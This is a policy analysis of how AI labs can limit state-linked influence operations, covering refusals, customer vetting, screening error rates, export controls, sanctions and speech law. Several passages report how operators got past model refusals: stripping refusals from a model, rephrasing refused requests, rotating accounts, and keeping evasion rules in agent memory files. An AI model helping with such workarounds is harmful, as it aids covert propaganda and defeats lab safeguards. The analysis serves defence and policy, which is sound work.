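Altering a model to remove its refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and CopyCop's model left mistakes in published articles. One article from February 2025 included the model's note that it would rewrite the text using knowledge up to January 2023. Other articles contained notes from the model that the source text was unclear. Dougan told a roundtable in Moscow that there were no very good models for spreading Russian news, and asked the state agency TASS for articles to train one.

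CopyCop nevertheless spread its content much further than A2Z, which had better models. Recorded Future found that CopyCop's stories regularly reached Categories Three and Four on the Breakout Scale and had previously reached Category Five. The AI articles were mostly filler that made the sites look established. Of 35 new American sites, only six had carried CopyCop's own fabrications or attracted mentions on social media. The stories that spread were fake interviews, deepfakes and dossiers, promoted by a circle of pro-Russian influencers. Refusing an operation like this a better text model would do little more than leave some telltale errors in its text.

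### What a refusal takes away

Defenders of refusal can reply that even if it doesn't stop an operation, it can slow the operators down, lower the quality of their work, limit the languages they can use, make them easier to detect, raise their expenses, or reveal their plans to investigators. The cases support some of these claims much better than others.

The time lost to a refusal matters most when the operation depends on the model. A2Z used AI at nearly every step and apparently lost almost three months, while the Chinese operators, who had staff and other models, lost two weeks at most. A2Z seems to be the exception, because OpenAI has repeatedly found operators adding AI to routines they already had, and most of such a routine remains in place when they lose a model.

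CopyCop's errors, and perhaps the Japanese hashtag, are some evidence of a loss of **quality**, but there is no evidence that this loss reduced the audience. The claim about **languages** has weakened, because CopyCop expanded into Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili while probably using a small downloaded model. But operators still value a good hosted model for disguise. The Russians who promoted the International Burke Institute told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

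How a refusal affects secrecy depends on what the operator uses instead. Human staff can leak files, as apparently happened at GoLaxy. No lab can monitor a model on the operator's own server, so a refusal that pushes the operator towards open weights may make the operation harder to detect.

The cost of running a small model does little to deter states. A Rybar-linked user asked ChatGPT to edit plans for influence work in Africa, and the most ambitious project had an annual budget of up to $600,000. Running a small model costs very little by comparison. The cost may matter more to a lone operator, such as the one in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to get around limits.

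The cases do show that labs learn about operations, but more from operators' use of the service than from the refusal. OpenAI learned about the Takaichi campaign because the user came back with a status report. Huo (2026) reports in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that Russian operatives' updates to their bosses revealed campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. A lab that turns an operator away at the first request learns only what that request contained. Learning about an operation also has to lead to action, and in the Takaichi case the platforms had removed many of the accounts months before OpenAI published its findings.

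Refusing a single request is also a weak safeguard because the user can rephrase it. In the Malaysian case, Claude recognised a fabricated dossier as material for political defamation, but Anthropic found that the user then negotiated milder wording and kept building it. In Bangui, the user wanted to name real people as militants to provoke the security forces to act against them. Claude refused, and the user switched to citing anonymous sources. That version may still have harmed the people concerned, but it was a weaker accusation than the user had first requested. When a request could put a particular person in prison or in danger, even a partial obstacle has some value.

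### Substitutes by medium

As of late 2026, the best open-weight language models, most of them Chinese, trail the leading hosted models by months. Replacements for other kinds of work are not as close a match. The last column of this table is a judgement based on the cases, because nobody has measured these costs.

| Medium | What operators can switch to | What a refusal probably costs them |
|---|---|---|
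| Text | Rival labs, DeepSeek, Qwen or Llama models, local writers | Some fluency and reliability |
| Voice | Other voice services, open-weight voice models, actors | Little for an anonymous narrator, more for a convincing copy of a known person |
| Video | Other video services, open-weight video models, editors and actors | Time, computing power and more visible errors |
| Agents that run accounts | Rival labs, software built on open weights, more staff | Weeks of rebuilding and testing |

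Operators already get voice and video from several suppliers. OpenAI reported that the Russian "Stop News" operators had ChatGPT write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. The Bangladeshi operator wrote stories with Claude and turned them into audio and video elsewhere. A text lab that refuses such a customer takes away the script, which is the easiest part to replace. A voice-cloning company has more influence over the result, because a fake recording of a president fails if the voice is wrong. None of these cases shows what an operator did after a voice company refused.

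A leading lab's refusal should matter most when operators use its model as an agent to run accounts. The A2Z operator relied on Claude to make decisions as well as write text, and an operation linked to an exiled Iranian opposition movement used a shared agent built on Claude that kept its instructions in long-term memory files. Replacing such a system takes more work than pasting a prompt into another chatbot. But the memory files are plain text, so the operators can reuse their lists of banned words, approved sources and evasion rules with another model.

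Even the strongest models were recently far from able to run a campaign alone. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model needed substantial human direction for most steps and could not manage personas and networks effectively on its own. With its full safety training, the model refused from the start and completed almost none of the tasks. Models have improved quickly since then, and the agents in Olejnik's IO Factory ran on open-weight models.

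A lab may be harder to replace as a customer's needs grow. Most of the evidence here concerns people who opened ordinary accounts under false pretences and needed only a chat window. A ministry that wants a tuned model, engineers on call and guaranteed service can't download all of that, so a refusal may hinder it more than the A2Z or Takaichi cases suggest.

### When substitution should count

A refusal prevents less harm when the customer can get the same help elsewhere. It prevents the least when the task is ordinary text in a widely used language and the customer already has staff, accounts and time. Suppose a foreign ministry wants its press releases translated, and the lab suspects that a few may later appear under false names. Refusing would barely slow any deception and would burden the ministry's legitimate work. A refusal prevents more of the harm when the customer needs AI agents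 or a tuned model, depends on one supplier, or has to act before an election or during a crisis.

The argument that another lab would supply the customer anyway is weaker than it seems. If the replacement is just as good, the customer gains nothing by buying from this lab, and the sale mainly benefits the lab. Labs also help make the argument true by acting on it. If every lab supplies an operator because the others would, the operator is never refused, whereas A2Z was refused twice.

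The availability of substitutes doesn't settle what a lab is responsible for. A useful test is whether the lab would take the job if it were the only possible supplier. If it would accept with reservations, as with the press releases, good substitutes can reasonably tip the decision towards supplying. If it would decline because the work itself is wrong, as with emails from invented foreign residents or a list of people to denounce as militants, the work is still wrong even if the police could use a DeepSeek model on their own server instead. The lab's responsibility also grows with its knowledge and effort. A company that reads the campaign plan and assigns engineers to it is much more responsible than one that unknowingly sells a subscription to a propagandist.

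## Finding out who is behind a request

A lab can weigh its responsibility for a government's campaign only if it knows a government is involved. Anthropic traced four influence cases to states, but its report does not describe a ministry or broadcaster opening an account in its own name in any of them.

### Why the state is rarely the customer

States often hire firms such as GoLaxy to do this work. Besides deniability, a firm offers skills that the client may lack.

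Some states work through organisations that look independent. The Emirati user in Anthropic's report set up a front NGO that copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation and published human rights reports written for the state. An internal document called the social media network's "independence" its "greatest strategic asset".

Government staff also sign up as individuals. The Iranian users registered with foreign phone numbers, and the people who wrote for Russian state media used separate accounts. A single consultant for Mali's security authorities used Claude to design a system for intercepting communications on all the country's mobile networks. Although that was surveillance rather than persuasion, it shows how much state work can go through one person's account.

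These arrangements can be innocent. A health ministry may hire an advertising agency for its vaccination campaign, and a press officer may pay for a chatbot personally because the purchasing department is slow. The use of an intermediary is a reason to ask who the client is, but it is weak evidence that the client has something to hide.

### LKM Company's 70 news sites

Over ten weeks in mid-2025, the operation run by LKM Company, the French advertising agency, registered domains for about 70 websites that looked like local newsrooms in different countries. Each had invented reporters and a matching account on X. Many of the 250 or more commenting accounts had AI-generated profile photos.

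The operators used Claude to write original articles and to rewrite real journalism. In every prompt, they specified the same data format, exact character limits and three or four links to other pages on the site, so that software could publish the articles automatically and search engines would rank the sites higher. Many ordinary marketing firms want the same things. The political content came from the rewriting, in which the operators turned one source story into versions with opposite slants for different audiences and added political angles to stories that had none.

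The sites published at least 8,913 articles, aimed mainly at the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Anthropic concluded that LKM was an influence-for-hire firm that changed sides depending on who paid it, which would explain why the sites contradicted each other.

The network's links to the Congo are the best clue to a client. It published 318 articles about the country, typically supporting the Congolese government on mineral deals and tensions with Rwanda. Most of the fake personas that followed the network's X accounts in its first weeks had ties to the Congo. On 11 September 2025, several sites published almost identical articles about the conflict with Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

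Anthropic thought this might reflect the interests of one or more customers with a stake in the conflict, but it couldn't identify any customer and found no evidence that a government directed the work. The customer could be the Congolese government, a mining investor or a political party. The 318 articles are less than 4% of the total, so even a confirmed Congolese client would leave most of the output unexplained.

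### BBS and Malaysia's 222 constituencies

BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, sold access to a platform for manipulating elections. The company presented it as a defensive product for countering disinformation, but its documentation advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem".

One account used Claude to build a platform that combined census data, electoral data and millions of voter records to target voters in each of Malaysia's 222 parliamentary constituencies with messages about race, religion and royalty. The platform also managed about 1,000 fake X accounts, and customers could set how many artificial views a target should receive. A fake news site called Malaysia Pulse republished rewritten articles, and the operators produced dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups.

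Someone asked for a million artificial views on the sitting prime minister's account, and BBS sought a contract with the national communications regulator. These facts suggest that the Malaysian state may have been involved, but Anthropic found no evidence that BBS won the contract, and its report does not establish that the prime minister or anyone in the government ordered the views, paid for them or knew about them. The request may have come from a paying client, or BBS may have been preparing a demonstration for a prospective one. The Russian and Chinese state articles on Malaysia Pulse are also weak evidence of foreign backing, since anyone can copy a published article.

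In both cases Anthropic could name the company but not the buyer. Investigators learned more when operators left names behind. The Emirati user's master file listed senior officials as the work's intended recipients. The French agency Viginum, which tracks foreign interference online, linked the fake news site Actu Méridien to Chinese state television because the site's administrator was a senior project manager at the broadcaster CGTN, according to Domino Theory's *France identifies network of fake news sites managed by Chinese state media*.

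### Country blocks and identity checks

The simplest check is to refuse service in certain countries. Anthropic excludes people located in unsupported countries such as Russia and China. It also excludes companies registered there and their employees, even those who work elsewhere (Meduza, *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban*, 2026).

A block like this stops people who don't try to get around it, but the Iranian institutions got around it. It doesn't stop an agency in France, even if the agency's clients are in a blocked country. It also shuts out independent journalists and dissidents in the blocked countries, who may need a good translation tool more than the state broadcaster does.

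Labs can also ask for proof of identity. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require business customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify who they are and how they use the service. Since April 2026, Anthropic has asked some users for a government ID and a selfie, for example after they accessed Claude from an unsupported region (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*, 2026).

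The results seem uneven. Some users with Chinese passports said they had lost access after a check, while others kept theirs. One of those who lost access said Anthropic had first approved the account. These are individual complaints, and by 12 November Anthropic had published no totals. They still illustrate a mismatch, because a passport establishes nationality while the rule concerns location and employer. Under that rule, a Chinese citizen who lives in a supported country and works for a local firm should pass. An Emirati official's contractor would also pass the check with a genuine document, because it wouldn't show the connection to the official.

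Payment details have a similar limit, because they identify whoever pays the lab, and when a client hires a firm, that is normally the firm. They are more useful for connecting accounts, such as the 29 that one operator in Bangladesh used in rotation, or for confirming a suspicion, as the subscription invoices did in the Central African case.

### Ownership rules

In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended the company's country restrictions to any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever the organisation operates. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even if their staff object. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* reported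 that the rule also covered customers who use Claude through cloud services.

Anthropic's current wording covers entities incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region. It also covers entities that people or organisations from such a region majority-own or control, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). Control matters because a state can run a company without owning half of it. Russian media reported the wording as a new ban in November 2026, but Meduza found that Anthropic's page had not changed since May.

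Access rules are harder to enforce than to write. In July 2026, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) described reports that Ant Group and ByteDance had reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services, and that Anthropic was stepping up detection. According to *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (The News International, 2026), the Financial Times had spoken to people familiar with the matter. Ant Group and ByteDance are large, well-known companies, and a small firm with a nominee owner would be much harder to spot.

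Resellers make users harder to identify, because the lab's direct customer may be a service that passes on requests from thousands of others. Anthropic forbids resale without its approval. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has reviewed outside platforms that connect users directly to its models, and it expects those platforms to investigate suspected violations.

Even if perfectly enforced, the ownership rule could miss the client behind a persuasion campaign. Ownership is a reasonable guide to who can give a company orders, but a client can buy a campaign from a company without owning any shares in it. The rule would also exclude a Chinese-owned carmaker's European subsidiary that wants help with its brochures, and it could admit a company owned by a government that isn't on the restricted list.

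### Questions, references and staged access

A lab considering a large or unusual contract can ask about the end client, including who commissioned the work, who is paying for it, who approves the text and whose name will appear on it. The last question is probably the most useful, because it distinguishes a campaign signed by a ministry from one attributed to an invented citizen without requiring the lab to judge the message.

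Customers can lie, and honest agencies often have to keep their clients' names secret. A lab can make it easier for agencies to disclose clients by promising confidentiality, as Anthropic does in its commercial terms for information that a customer marks confidential. If an agency's contract still prevents it from naming the client, the agency can at least say whether the client is a government or a political party, and in which country. A written answer is useful even if it turns out to be false, because the lab can then act on a clear breach without having to prove who the client was.

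References from clients add little, because commercial clients could truthfully have vouched for LKM, or for the Kenyan operator, who used the same template to promote retail brands. Public records can reveal more. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf, and linked it to a vendor called S2T Unlocking Cyberspace. The journalism network Forbidden Stories had described an S2T surveillance product in February 2023, using a brochure from leaked Colombian military files. A search for the company's name would have found that report, if the customer had given the name. Tips from other investigators partly fill this gap, as they did in the Kenyan and Central African cases.

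With staged access, the lab starts a new customer on low volumes and ordinary features, and adds more once it has seen what the customer does with them. This limits what a dishonest customer can do before a review. A cap of 100 articles a month would have kept LKM from publishing thousands in that time. But a patient one can behave well during the trial, and a legitimate campaign that hires an agency three weeks before an election can't wait for the trial to end.

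### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a lab has 1,000,000 business accounts, and 200 of them belong to influence operators. All the figures in this example are illustrative. An automatic screen catches 80% of the operators and wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts. A second check of the flagged accounts catches 90% of the operators among them and wrongly flags 2% of the legitimate customers.

| Stage | Operators flagged | Legitimate accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
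|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic screen | 160 | 9,998 | 1.6% |
| Second check | 144 | about 200 | 42% |

The screen flags 160 of the 200 operators (80%) but also about 10,000 of the 999,800 legitimate accounts (1%), so more than 98 of every 100 accounts it flags are legitimate. For half of its flags to be right, it would have to wrongly flag only about one legitimate account in 6,250.

The second check makes flags much more reliable, but 56 of the 200 operators are missed. It works this well only if it relies on different evidence from the first. If both checks react to the same feature, such as a hidden location, an innocent customer who triggered the first will probably trigger the second. If the second check wrongly flagged 20% of those customers instead of 2%, about 2,000 false alarms would remain and fewer than 7% of flags would be right.

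Real misuse may be rarer still. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) covers 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of American conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002% of conversations, or one in 50,000, broke Anthropic's election rules. The second figure counts conversations rather than accounts and leaves out misuse that looks harmless. But if misuse were that rare, only about one in 600 flags from a screen with the same error rates would be correct.

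The screen's flags are more often right when a lab applies it to fewer and riskier customers. Suppose 1,000 firms ask for a tuned model or a high-volume account for political messaging, and 50 of them are operators. It would flag 40 operators and about 10 legitimate firms, so four in five flags would be right. That is optimistic, because genuine campaign firms resemble operators more than bakeries do. If the screen wrongly flagged 10% of the legitimate firms, it would flag 95 of them along with the 40 operators, and about 30% of flags would be right. That share is still nearly 20 times higher than when a lab screens everyone, so the expensive checks are best used on these customers.

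### What a flag justifies

If the lab banned every account that the automatic screen flagged, it would shut out about 62 legitimate customers for each operator it removed. Those customers would disproportionately be people who do some of the same things as operators. Campaigners send many versions of one political message. Journalists paste in propaganda and ask about named politicians. Translators turn state media articles into fluent English, sometimes for clients they never meet. A reporter under an authoritarian government may hide their location for safety.

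The number of accounts makes careful review difficult. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts for violations of all kinds between July and December 2025, or about 7,900 a day. If only 1% of those bans were mistakes, 14,500 people or firms wrongly lost access.

A lab has milder options than a ban. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to warn a user, slow down or limit their access, suspend them or end the account. An automatic flag with a 1.6% chance of being right can justify a closer look, and perhaps a question to the customer. After the second check raises that chance to 42%, a person should read the evidence and give the customer a chance to explain before the lab closes the account. A lab can act faster when the harm is immediate.

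Rules can also make a lab less dependent on guessing who its customers are. In October 2026, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) put its bans on fake accounts, hidden sponsors and the tools for running them in one section covering both political and commercial deception. The company banned the accounts behind the LKM and BBS operations without learning who the clients were, because the fake newsrooms and fake accounts broke its rules regardless of who paid for them. The new policy also gives legitimate users more freedom, dropping the blanket ban on personalised vote targeting and removing journalism from its list of high-risk uses, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. A screen that still treated personalised campaign messages as proof of misuse would now flag customers for permitted work.

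A customer's identity matters more when it asks a lab to build something for it. Closing a journalist's account two weeks before an election does serious damage, so the lab should have good evidence first. It needs much less evidence to decline to tune a model for an agency that won't say whether its client is a government, since the agency loses only a service it never had. The lab may turn away some honest agencies, but it doesn't have to accuse any of them of running an influence operation.

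## Checking export control, sanctions and speech law

Once a lab has a fair idea of who its customer is, it can check whether the law allows the sale. An American lab must check whether export control covers what it would supply, whether the government has restricted the customer or the purpose, and whether laws on speech and foreign influence apply to the work. As of early December 2026, the law rules out many customers but contains almost nothing about persuasion. No general US restriction would have stopped a lab from selling to the operators in France, Turkey and the Emirates whose accounts Anthropic closed.

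### Whether export control covers the product

The main US export controls are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. They cover goods, software and technical information. A company looks up its product on the Commerce Control List, which includes items such as advanced chips, and checks whether exporting it to a given country requires a licence. Unlisted products can usually be exported without one, unless the destination is under embargo or the government has restricted the buyer or the purpose.

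Persuasion tools do not appear on the US Commerce Control List, the US Munitions List of weapons and other military items, or the EU's list of dual-use items, which are civilian goods with military uses. China has probably come closest to controlling their export. In 2020, while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, China restricted exports of technology for personalised recommendations and speech synthesis, though this protects a Chinese asset rather than foreign audiences.

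The munitions rules also cover military training and advice for foreign forces. A lab could therefore need the State Department's approval to send engineers to teach a foreign army's psychological operations unit, even though the lab's model is not on any control list.

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added the weights of certain advanced models to the Commerce Control List, where they remained only briefly. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the entry covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Because the test was the scale of training, it made no difference whether the buyer wanted the model for persuasion or for routine paperwork.

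BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. On 19 November 2026 it formally withdrew most of the rule, including the entry for weights (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The table shows which restrictions remain on each form of supply to a foreign government.

| Form of supply | Is it an export under the US regulations? | Does it need a licence by default? |
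|---|---|---|
| Chat account or API | Generally not, because the customer never receives the software | No |
| Tuned model that the lab hosts | Generally not, unless the customer receives the weights | No |
| Installation on the government's own machines abroad | Yes | Usually not, now that the entry for weights is gone |
| Weights published for anyone | No, because published software falls outside the regulations | No |

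BIS's treatment of hosted access goes back to a 2009 advisory opinion, in which it reasoned that a company renting out computing capacity supplies a service and ships nothing to the user. For persuasion tools, the odd result is that export control applies most clearly when a ministry installs a private copy of a model, barely applies when the lab generates the ministry's text on its own servers, and does not apply at all when a developer publishes the model for anyone to download, including every ministry.

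### The November 2026 rule on remote use of chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has now extended export controls to one kind of remote use. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the sender knows the centre will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

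The rule concerns computing power rather than what customers do with it. Its threshold is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, which is equivalent to roughly 2,500 Nvidia H100s at about 4,700 units each. Influence operations need far less. If each of the 8,913 articles on LKM's fake news sites took 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that models produce, a single chip generating 1,000 tokens a second would have written them all in about two and a half hours.

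BIS names "weaponized disinformation" among the dangers that justify the rule, alongside weapons of mass destruction and cyber-espionage. Yet the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of social media companies, because they "do not pose the same national security threat". The exemption makes more sense if the worry is who can train a powerful model than if it is disinformation, since recommender systems determine which posts people see.

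The legal basis for controlling remote use is also unsettled. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about earlier data centre deals contestable, and the House of Representatives has passed a separate bill on remote access by 369 to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

### Whether the government has restricted the customer

BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence for products they could otherwise buy freely. Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) reported that BIS added the two spyware companies in November 2021, with a presumption that it would refuse any licence application. A lab needs a licence to install a model for a listed company. The listing alone restricts a chat account less, because it covers products and a hosted model is generally a service.

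Entity List restrictions do not currently extend automatically to subsidiaries of listed companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended them to affiliates in September 2025, then suspended the change that November. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. A lab that applies its own ownership rule, as Anthropic does, is therefore stricter about subsidiaries than the Entity List.

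A company may be missing from the list even though officials consider it a risk. A US government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*).

Countries' export control status also changes for reasons unrelated to propaganda. *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commerce Department opened the way for the Emirati government to get many sensitive technologies, including AI chips, without a licence. Emirati officials were behind one of the four influence operations that Anthropic traced to a state.

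### Military and intelligence customers

US rules restrict exports to military users in a few countries, including China and Russia. Stricter rules apply to military intelligence bodies in those countries, Iran and some others. The stricter rules cover every product subject to the regulations, however ordinary, and also forbid Americans to support such a body without a licence, including by performing a service for it. This ban on support covers hosted access, so a lab that knowingly gave Russia's GRU a chat account without a licence would be breaking the rule even though it had exported nothing.

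The rule can be hard to apply to propaganda. Whether a lab could serve the Chinese army's psychological operations unit, one of GoLaxy's listed clients, may depend on whether the unit counts as an intelligence organisation. China's internet regulator, another GoLaxy client, is a civilian body that the military rules don't cover.

A lab can't escape these rules by choosing not to find out who the client is. Under the regulations, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from deliberate avoidance of the facts. A lab that has a client's name, or an obvious clue to it, should check before going further.

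### Sanctions

Sanctions are the strongest legal bar to most requests for persuasion tools because they cover services as well as goods. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) freezes the property of people and organisations on its list and generally forbids Americans to deal with them. The ban automatically covers any company that is at least half owned by listed parties. OFAC can fine a company even if it did not know it was dealing with a listed party. This gives labs a reason to screen names that does not arise under the export rules, which depend on what a company knows.

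In December 2024 the U.S. Treasury used these powers to sanction the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation, and its director, Valery Korovin. *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia* accuses the centre of using generative AI to make deepfakes and false stories about candidates in that year's American election. According to the Treasury, the GRU directed the work and helped pay for at least 100 websites that imitated news outlets, an AI server, and the rent of the apartment that housed the server.

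The centre had built its own server to avoid foreign hosting companies that would block it, so the listing did not take away its model. The listing did bar American companies from selling the centre a better one, and it exposed the network's helpers in the United States to penalties. Its legal basis was interference in a US election and ties to the GRU, and the Treasury did not need to show that AI was involved.

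The same announcement lists a subsidiary of Iran's Revolutionary Guards that planned operations to stir up American voters. Iran is also under a broad US embargo, so the Iranian institutions that used Claude were off limits to an American lab whether or not they were on a sanctions list.

The EU has gone further than the United States in one respect, by naming AI services in its sanctions. Under its October 2025 package, EU companies may no longer offer AI services to Russia, according to *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2033*, a summary by Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board. Other services for the Russian government need prior authorisation (Arendt's *EU adopts 19th package of restrictive measures against Russia*). The AI ban depends on the customer, not the message, so it would stop a European voice company from narrating a Russian vaccination notice as well as from making a fake recording.

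EU law also bans companies from broadcasting content from RT, Sputnik and other listed Russian outlets, or helping others broadcast it. In 2022, the EU's General Court upheld the ban on RT's French channel. A European lab that wrote captions for a Sputnik broadcast would have to consider the broadcasting ban too.

### The exemption for informational materials

US sanctions have an exception for speech. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most sanctions programmes, gives the president no power to restrict trade in "information or informational materials", including publications, films, photographs and news feeds. Congress added the exemption in 1988 and widened it in 1994. An American can sell a finished book to a reader in Tehran despite the embargo.

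The exemption for informational materials probably doesn't cover articles that a lab's model writes for an editor at a sanctioned outlet, though the lab might argue that it does. The Treasury's regulations exclude material "not fully created and in existence" on the date of the deal, and these articles don't exist until the model writes them. The regulations also exclude substantive changes to existing material and help with creating or marketing it.

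Courts have accepted the Treasury's distinction. In 1990 a federal court in New York let the Treasury stop the broadcaster ABC from paying Cuba for live coverage of the Pan American Games, which had not yet taken place. In 2011 an appeals court in Philadelphia upheld the conviction of Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer who had sold software and advice to Iranian companies. But in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, so the outcome of a new challenge would be harder to predict.

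After publishers sued, the Treasury in 2004 authorised Americans to edit and translate works by authors in Iran, Cuba and Sudan, but the authorisation did not cover dealings with those countries' governments. By analogy, a dissident novelist who wants an AI model to translate their work into English has a much better case than a ministry that wants the same. The novelist still needs a lab that offers service in their country.

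Platforms that carry other people's speech have a stronger claim to the exemption for informational materials than a lab whose model produces the speech. In 2020 federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, partly because they found that the videos users share are informational materials. An AI product that only stored or transmitted a customer's finished videos would resemble TikTok, but one that made the videos would resemble Amirnazmi's consulting.

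### Laws on speech and foreign influence

The US has no general law against companies helping others persuade the public, and the First Amendment protects much false political speech. The rules that apply mostly require disclosure. The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign government to register with the Justice Department and label what they distribute. A lab would be unlikely to become a foreign agent by selling a foreign government a subscription, but it might if its staff wrote a ministry's campaign for American readers. In February 2025 the attorney general limited criminal charges under the Act to conduct resembling traditional espionage, so the Act's requirements remain but the threat of prosecution is weaker.

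Britain's criminal offence of foreign interference fits covert persuasion much better. Under the National Security Act 2023, it carries up to 14 years in prison. It can apply when someone acting for a foreign power makes a misrepresentation in order to interfere, for example with British political processes. Misrepresentation includes lying about one's identity or purpose, and can include presenting true facts in a misleading way. The invented mother who repeats a ministry's accurate vaccination notice could therefore count as a misrepresentation, though the notice itself would hardly amount to interference.

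The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires deepfakes to be labelled. It also requires disclosure of AI-written text published to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. These duties fall on whoever uses the system, normally the customer, and a covert operator will ignore them. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its ban on manipulative practices covers the EU market and use within the EU, so it doesn't stop a European company from selling such a system elsewhere.

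### The EU's rule on surveillance tools

Unlike the American list of products, the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation includes a control on unlisted tools based on their effect on human rights. It covers cyber-surveillance items, which are products specially designed for covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunication systems. An exporter needs authorisation for an unlisted item if the authorities tell it that the item may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If the exporter's own checks reveal such a use, it must tell the authorities, who decide whether to require authorisation.

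A model that writes posts falls outside the definition because it isn't designed for surveillance, but other parts of a persuasion system might be covered. A European exporter of a system like GoLaxy's would have to determine whether its monitoring module was specially designed for covert surveillance. If the exporter split the writing component from the monitoring module, the writing component could be exported without control.

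The EU's dual-use regulation defines export to include making software available electronically to people outside the EU. This wording fits downloads better than hosted services, whose customers can run the software but can't obtain a copy. Member states may also control unlisted items on grounds of public security or human rights, so one government could restrict exports of a persuasion tool without waiting for the others.

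### What governments learned from spyware

Spyware is the closest precedent for controlling a tool that private companies sell to states. Governments have tried controlling the product, blacklisting companies and adopting voluntary codes.

In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 exporting countries, agreed to control systems for running "intrusion software". The first American draft rule, in 2015, alarmed security researchers, who feared they would need licences to share software flaws with colleagues abroad. The United States renegotiated the terms and did not issue its rule until 2021. The worry persists, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Next Phase of Pall Mall Process Begins* warns that references to "researcher controls" in a newer code could lead to restrictive licensing.

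That newer code comes from the Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France launched in 2024. Its 2025 code of practice for states is, by its own terms, "voluntary and non-binding", and 27 countries have signed it. On 11 November 2026 the process adopted guidelines for companies. Of the 43 countries at the conference, 14 endorsed the guidelines, including the United States, according to *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026).

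The guidelines ask companies to vet customers, build in technical safeguards, watch for abuse and stop sales and support where serious misuse is a credible risk. They carry no penalties, and pressure is supposed to come from the governments that buy the tools and license their export. Starks (2026) reported in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* that the digital rights group Access Now had wanted mandatory kill switches and stronger checks on customers. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a research institute, told Starks there is no clear way to track what countries are doing to carry out the commitments.

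Amirfar's *Tackling Spyware Abuse* (2026) calls for a binding, enforceable legal framework, and Brockmann's *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (2026) sets out how states can apply the export controls they already have. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) found that current policy does not adequately address how opaque brokers and resellers are. Labs that sell through cloud resellers or advertising agencies have the same problem.

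### Where the comparison with spyware fails

Victims of spyware are easier to identify than targets of covert persuasion. In July 2026 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Bahrain could not claim immunity from a lawsuit by two dissidents, who allege that it infected their computers in London with FinFisher spyware in 2011 (Computer Weekly's *Bahrain cannot claim sovereign immunity for spyware attack against UK dissidents* (2026)). The ruling came 15 years after the alleged infection, but the dissidents could point to specific computers. A Peruvian reader who thinks less of Ukraine after reading a planted article has no infected device and may never know that anything happened.

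Hacking and persuasion are also different acts. Breaking into someone's phone is a crime in most countries unless the state has authorised it, so a regulator can start by assuming that the tool needs a justification. Persuasion is a normal part of politics, and governments have good reasons to do it. When it is wrong, the reason is usually that something was concealed.

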